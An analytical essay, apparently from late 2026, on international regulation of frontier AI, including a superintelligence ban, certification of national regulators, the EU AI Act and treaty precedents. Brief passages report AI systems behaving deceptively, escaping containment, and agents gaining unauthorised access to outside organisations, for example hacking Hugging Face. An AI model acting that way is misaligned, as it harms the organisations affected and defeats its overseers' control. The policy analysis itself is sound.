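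The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States, China, the EU and India all belong to it, and 21 members can negotiate more easily than 193. But it works by consensus and its communiqués are not binding, so the result could resemble the New Delhi declaration. Burnham could raise expectations by first passing the AI law that Labour promised in 2024, but according to Business Quarter, he has indicated that the international principles should come first.

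### A treaty to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners think all these proposals are too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning.

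Supporters fear an irreversible loss of control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a broader appeal from September 2025, adds that some systems already behave deceptively while developers give them more freedom to act. It asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that companies whose products keep escaping containment cannot regulate themselves. He thinks people could still have controllable AI tools for science and medicine. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that company leaders' warnings justify urgent international regulation, which need not mean a ban.

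One serious objection to a ban on superintelligence is that nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so the ban would have to apply to something that comes earlier, such as large training runs or AI that improves itself. Aguirre already demands a halt to recursive self-improvement, and licences before development as well as before release. But METR could not measure how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic to within a factor of two, even with the company's help. A ban on self-improvement would need a much clearer line between an AI that helps researchers and one that replaces them.

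The condition for ending the ban is also vague. If most scientists in Aldia thought superintelligence was safe and most in Berun disagreed, someone would have to decide whether the condition had been met. Critics add that a long ban would delay medical and scientific benefits, and that whoever enforced it would gain great power over everyone else's research. Supporters can reply that losing control would be worse than a delay. That reply is convincing if the danger is as large as they believe, but their opponents dispute that it is.

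Opponents also say that states would cheat, and the Soviet Union is a strong example. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. Western governments suspected a violation, but they got a detailed account only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. That long delay is also a reason to worry about relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project.

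Supporters can point to the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, which governments agreed to before any army had used them widely. The ban was made under the same convention that has failed to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. Armies had little use for blinding lasers but expect to gain a great deal from autonomous weapons. Whether governments would accept a ban on superintelligence probably depends on how much they expect to gain from it. A government that expects to control it would be giving up the most powerful weapon it could have, but would lose nothing by a ban if it expected superintelligence to escape its control.

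## Building an international system from national regulators

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence start with the prohibition and leave enforcement details for later. Another approach starts with existing national regulators. Each government would supervise the developers on its own territory under shared rules, and an international body would check how well each government does so. Airlines and banks have worked under systems of this kind for decades, even in countries that distrust each other.

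### How aviation and finance do it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for flying but cannot ground an airline. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) explains that ICAO audits each state's oversight of aviation and publishes the results, and that other countries act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's regulator falls short of ICAO's standards. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes for more than two years. China accepts a foreign flight crew's licence only if it meets ICAO's standards, so the United States and China already enforce some of the same rules.

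Finance has a similar system without a treaty. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF examines a country's laws and judges whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list. Foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, so the countries lose business.

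The strongest argument for building an international system from national AI regulators is that it would avoid many of the problems of regulating across borders. OpenAI would answer to American officials and DeepSeek to Chinese ones, so neither would have to hand an unreleased model to a rival government. An order to stop training would come from a government with courts and police to enforce it. The international body would only have to judge whether each government was regulating its companies properly, and a government that wasn't would lose trade.

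But these systems work badly when the most powerful member is at fault. The FAA let Boeing do much of the safety certification of its 737 MAX, and other regulators largely accepted the result. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to follow. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on disclosing who owns companies, yet it has never put the country on the grey list. In AI, one country builds most of the strongest models, so other countries would depend heavily on its regulator.

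Governments also share more interests in aviation than in AI, since none of them gains when a rival's airliner crashes. The aviation system also grew slowly. States signed the convention behind ICAO in 1944, but ICAO began compulsory safety audits of all its members only in 1999. An opinion piece in UN Today contrasts this with AI, saying that "Frontier AI is giving us a few years at best."

### Certifying countries instead of companies

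Trager and colleagues would apply the aviation model to AI through an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries rather than companies or models. If Aldia, Berun and other states joined, it would work like this:

1. The IAIO develops minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Berun writes the standards into its own law. In one version, a developer needs a licence to train or release a model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations. Companies that use a lot of compute for training also need licences, as do data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
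3. The IAIO checks whether Berun's law meets the standards and whether Berun's regulator can enforce it, then grants or refuses a certificate for the whole country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.
5. In the strictest version, a country gets a certificate only if it has written these trade bans into its own law.

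The last step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a state usually harms the punisher too, so each member hopes another will do it. If the ban is already law, a government has to act to avoid imposing it.

The threat of losing market access works only if member countries buy enough of a country's exports. Suppose Berun exports AI products worth $100 billion a year, and following the rules costs it $30 billion. If certified countries buy 45 per cent of those exports, Berun would lose $45 billion by staying out, so it joins. If Aldia, which buys 20 per cent, then leaves and reopens its market, Berun would lose only $25 billion by leaving, so it has a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could set off a cascade of this kind.

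They still have good grounds for tying the rules to trade. A 2022 review they cite, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those with links to trade or finance did much better.

The design also protects secrets fairly well, because the IAIO examines Berun's regulator, which in turn oversees Berun's companies. A poorer country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead of building an expensive agency. Writing the standards without access to secrets is harder. To know whether 10²⁴ operations is still a sensible threshold, for example, the IAIO would have to know how efficient the best training methods had become. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets only a few staff see the intelligence it receives from governments, but they expect leading states to withhold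 some information anyway.

The standards would also have to change quickly. The bodies that write most international technical standards usually revise them every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The paper suggests that a group of like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds faster, though with less legitimacy. It also suggests that the United States and China might start with something less contentious, such as incident response plans.

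### Where the certificate would fail

Trade penalties would put the least pressure on the countries that matter most. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China is building its own supply, so a threat to withhold chips would add little pressure. A government that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead might also value that lead far more than the exports it would lose.

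Customs officers would also have trouble, because nobody can tell from a finished program which model helped write it. If a company in Aldia builds a product on an open-weight model from Berun, the model never passes through customs. Certified countries would need records of which models each supplier had used, and suppliers would have a reason to falsify those records.

A certificate would also provide little information about any particular model. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Berun's regulator could therefore do everything the IAIO asked and still license a dangerous model.

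The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes anything a state builds directly for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer and hoped that civilian rules would provide practice for them. Starting with civilian AI was reasonable in 2023, when most of the risk came from private companies, but civilian rules would not reassure a government that mainly fears its rival's army.

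They also assumed that countries with advanced AI would soon require licences and make developers liable for harm. Three years later, the United States has no such federal system, and the laws in California and New York require reports rather than licences. An IAIO founded now would have no federal AI regulator to examine in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

### The European Union's binding rules

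The EU has gone further than the aviation model. Its AI Act binds 27 countries, and one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. Some other parts of the Act start even later. For example, certain organisations that use high-risk AI will not have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That is 16 months after the date set in the original law.

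According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

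So far the AI Office has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

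The summer's incidents were the first real test of the rules. The AI Office questioned OpenAI about the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

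Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that it mainly regulates models on the EU market and exempts much of the research and testing before release. It also exempts military uses. The EU's powers are therefore weakest over models that a company keeps in an American laboratory.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself, and to follow up its questions, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

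### Why other states can't simply copy it

EU governments can rely on the AI Act because they had already given up a good deal of independence. They are bound by the judgments of a shared court, which can fine governments that disobey. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling about its judges. Poland refused, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. No world body can enforce its decisions against the United States or China in this way.

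The single market also makes membership valuable for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A government that objected to the AI Act could escape it completely only by leaving the EU, and it would then lose its place in the market too. Britain left anyway, but its departure came more than three and a half years after the referendum. A state would lose much less by leaving an agreement that dealt only with AI.

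The EU has some influence beyond its borders because any developer that wants European customers must follow the AI Act. But if the Act became too demanding, a company could keep its newest model out of Europe and continue developing it at home.

### Designs for a treaty or an agency

Proposals for a wider system differ mainly in how much power they would take from national governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes four kinds of body. One would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Another would set safety standards, help states apply them, and might also monitor compliance. The third, a collaborative, would spread access to AI, much as Gavi does for vaccines. The fourth, a joint laboratory, would do safety research on the model of CERN, the European physics centre. Only the standards body resembles a regulator, and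 the paper does not settle how to persuade states to join it. A broader review, LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, describes seven models and criticisms of each.

Scholefield and colleagues would let their network of testing institutes order a pause, but a summary of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, says states "will bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing the treaty".

In Gan's model, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of a US–China pause, relies on each country's threat to resume development rather than on an agency. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint is the rational choice for each country. The second part, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification,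 reporting and independent audits.

| Design | Who joins | What triggers a duty | Who enforces it | What discourages leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any state that can earn a certificate | Training compute, company size or data centre size | Home regulators, backed by other states' trade bans | Loss of markets and perhaps chips |
| Standards body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | States, possibly with industry | Standards the body would set | National governments, perhaps with outside monitoring | An open question |
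| Scholefield and colleagues | States that sign the treaty | A compute threshold | Institutes order a pause and states carry it out | Incentives that members would have to agree |
| Plan A, as Gan models it | The United States and China | The start of the pause | Each country, by threatening to resume | A renewed race |
| Martin and Kelly | The United States and China | Frontier development | The two states, with independent audits | Each state's own interest in restraint |

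In all five designs, a company stops training only if a national government acts. The designs differ more in what would keep that government from reversing its decision. Trade penalties are a suitable deterrent for countries that depend on others for chips or customers. The threat of a renewed race is a suitable deterrent for the United States and China, but it weakens if the time available to respond shrinks during a pause.

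The two methods could be combined, with the United States and China restraining each other directly and then using trade to bring in everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes some of the same parts. An international agency would monitor national regulators, supported by an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a coalition led by the two powers, although its limits are much stricter. The weakness of any such plan is that it first needs a US–China agreement, which is the hardest part to negotiate.

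An agreement could also begin with few details. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that members promise to build the means of enforcement and to negotiate an international organisation later. Members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. This might get a treaty signed sooner, but Aldia and Berun would accept a limit before knowing who would check compliance.

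### What nuclear inspectors can count

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and look for gaps of that size between a state's records and its stocks. They can do this because the material is scarce, measurable and impossible to copy. Chips are much the same in these respects, unlike a model's weights, which can be copied.

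Iraq also fooled the IAEA's inspectors, running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they checked the sites it had declared. The full extent of the programme came out only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later gained wider rights of access and began to use intelligence from its members. Hidden data centres would create the same problem for an AI agency.

Trager and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of the five nuclear powers it recognises. Those states support the system partly because it keeps other countries from catching up. The "IAEA for AI" that some people call for would have to restrain the leading countries first, which the IAEA has never done.

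A member of the NPT can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, so other governments had more than three years to respond, though they failed to stop it. AI development could move much faster. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 of Berun's chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, so a state could finish three such runs within the notice period.

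### What START, the ozone treaty and the germ weapons ban add

START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty, is a closer model for an agreement between the United States and China because it bound two equals and placed no agency above them. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so each side could count missiles and launchers instead of every warhead. Satellites could photograph the silos, and inspectors could check the data that the two sides exchanged. An AI agreement would similarly count chips instead of training runs. But unlike a missile silo, which has a single purpose, a data centre can switch within a day from serving hospitals to training a prohibited model.

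START also shows how much such a system depends on both sides wanting it. When Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, in 2023, the United States could do little except withhold its own data in return. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. Such work is useful preparation, but both governments would still have to be willing to let inspectors in.

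The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best model for changing a limit over time. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without every parliament having to ratify the change. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members can bind everyone. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, because a fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year.

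The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Poorer members got extra time and a fund to help them comply. A member could leave only after four years under the limits, and then had to give a year's notice. Every country eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol was much easier to carry out because companies found substitutes for most of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted. A company that gives up a stronger AI model has no equivalent to sell instead. Violations of the protocol also leave traces in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves nothing there for another country to measure. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China without entering a factory, and emissions then fell.

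The Biological Weapons Convention relies mainly on national governments to enforce it. Each member must ban biological weapons on its own territory, but the Soviet government secretly ran the kind of programme it was responsible for preventing. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violations and feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets.

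A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can grow into a large stock. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it needs far more equipment. Running a stolen model or testing a new method on a few chips is much closer to the biological case. An agreement could therefore borrow from the START nuclear arms treaties for large data centres, but it has no good precedent for small-scale research.

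### Law at home or principles abroad

The case for passing domestic law first is that a state cannot keep a treaty commitment it has no legal power to enforce. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but the US Congress did not pass the law requiring American companies to cooperate until October 1998. The law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow. If President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to cap AI training, he would likewise need a new law, or a disputed use of emergency powers, to impose the cap on OpenAI.

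Domestic law also lets a government show its rivals that it limits its own companies. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. By the time of the negotiations, U.S. companies already faced limits at home, which gave them a reason to want the same limits for foreign competitors.

The argument for agreeing internationally first is that a country that acts alone burdens its own companies and cannot be sure that others will follow. National laws can also drift apart. The EU's compute threshold is already ten times lower than California's, and once companies have built their procedures around one figure, they will resist another. Agreement on principles could keep such differences small. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the principles of the Manchester Compact to come before a British AI law.

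Principles alone would not have helped with the Chemical Weapons Convention, though, because its members had agreed on detailed rules and the United States still could not apply them to its companies on time. Governments can build their own regulators while they negotiate the international system. Trager and colleagues recommended this approach and thought states could agree on the system's structure within six months of a summit.

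Some domestic powers, such as a right to test models before release or to demand reports about their internal use, would slow a country's developers only slightly, even if no other country acted. A cap on training would slow them much more, so a legislature could make it conditional. Congress, for example, could pass a cap that would take effect only when China adopted an equivalent one that the United States could verify. The EU tried something similar before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, when it promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent whatever other countries did and by 30 per cent if they made comparable efforts. It judged that they had not, and kept to 20. A conditional law protects a country from acting alone, but it does not make other countries join.

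American politics may now allow more AI regulation than it did in the summer. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees an opportunity for talks with Congress about global rules, though she expects them to take time. Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, had already proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, according to Mills. Trump could still veto such a law.

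A crisis might bring international agreement before national regulators are in place. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Governments could then agree on principles within days, just as they agreed on nuclear accident warnings within months of Chernobyl. Training inspectors and creating a regulator would take longer, which is a good reason to start now.

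Britain could begin with its own testing institute, whose access to unreleased models still depends on developers' consent. Without waiting for the G20, Parliament could give the institute a legal right to access models before their release in Britain. Burnham would then be asking other governments to adopt a rule already in force in Britain.
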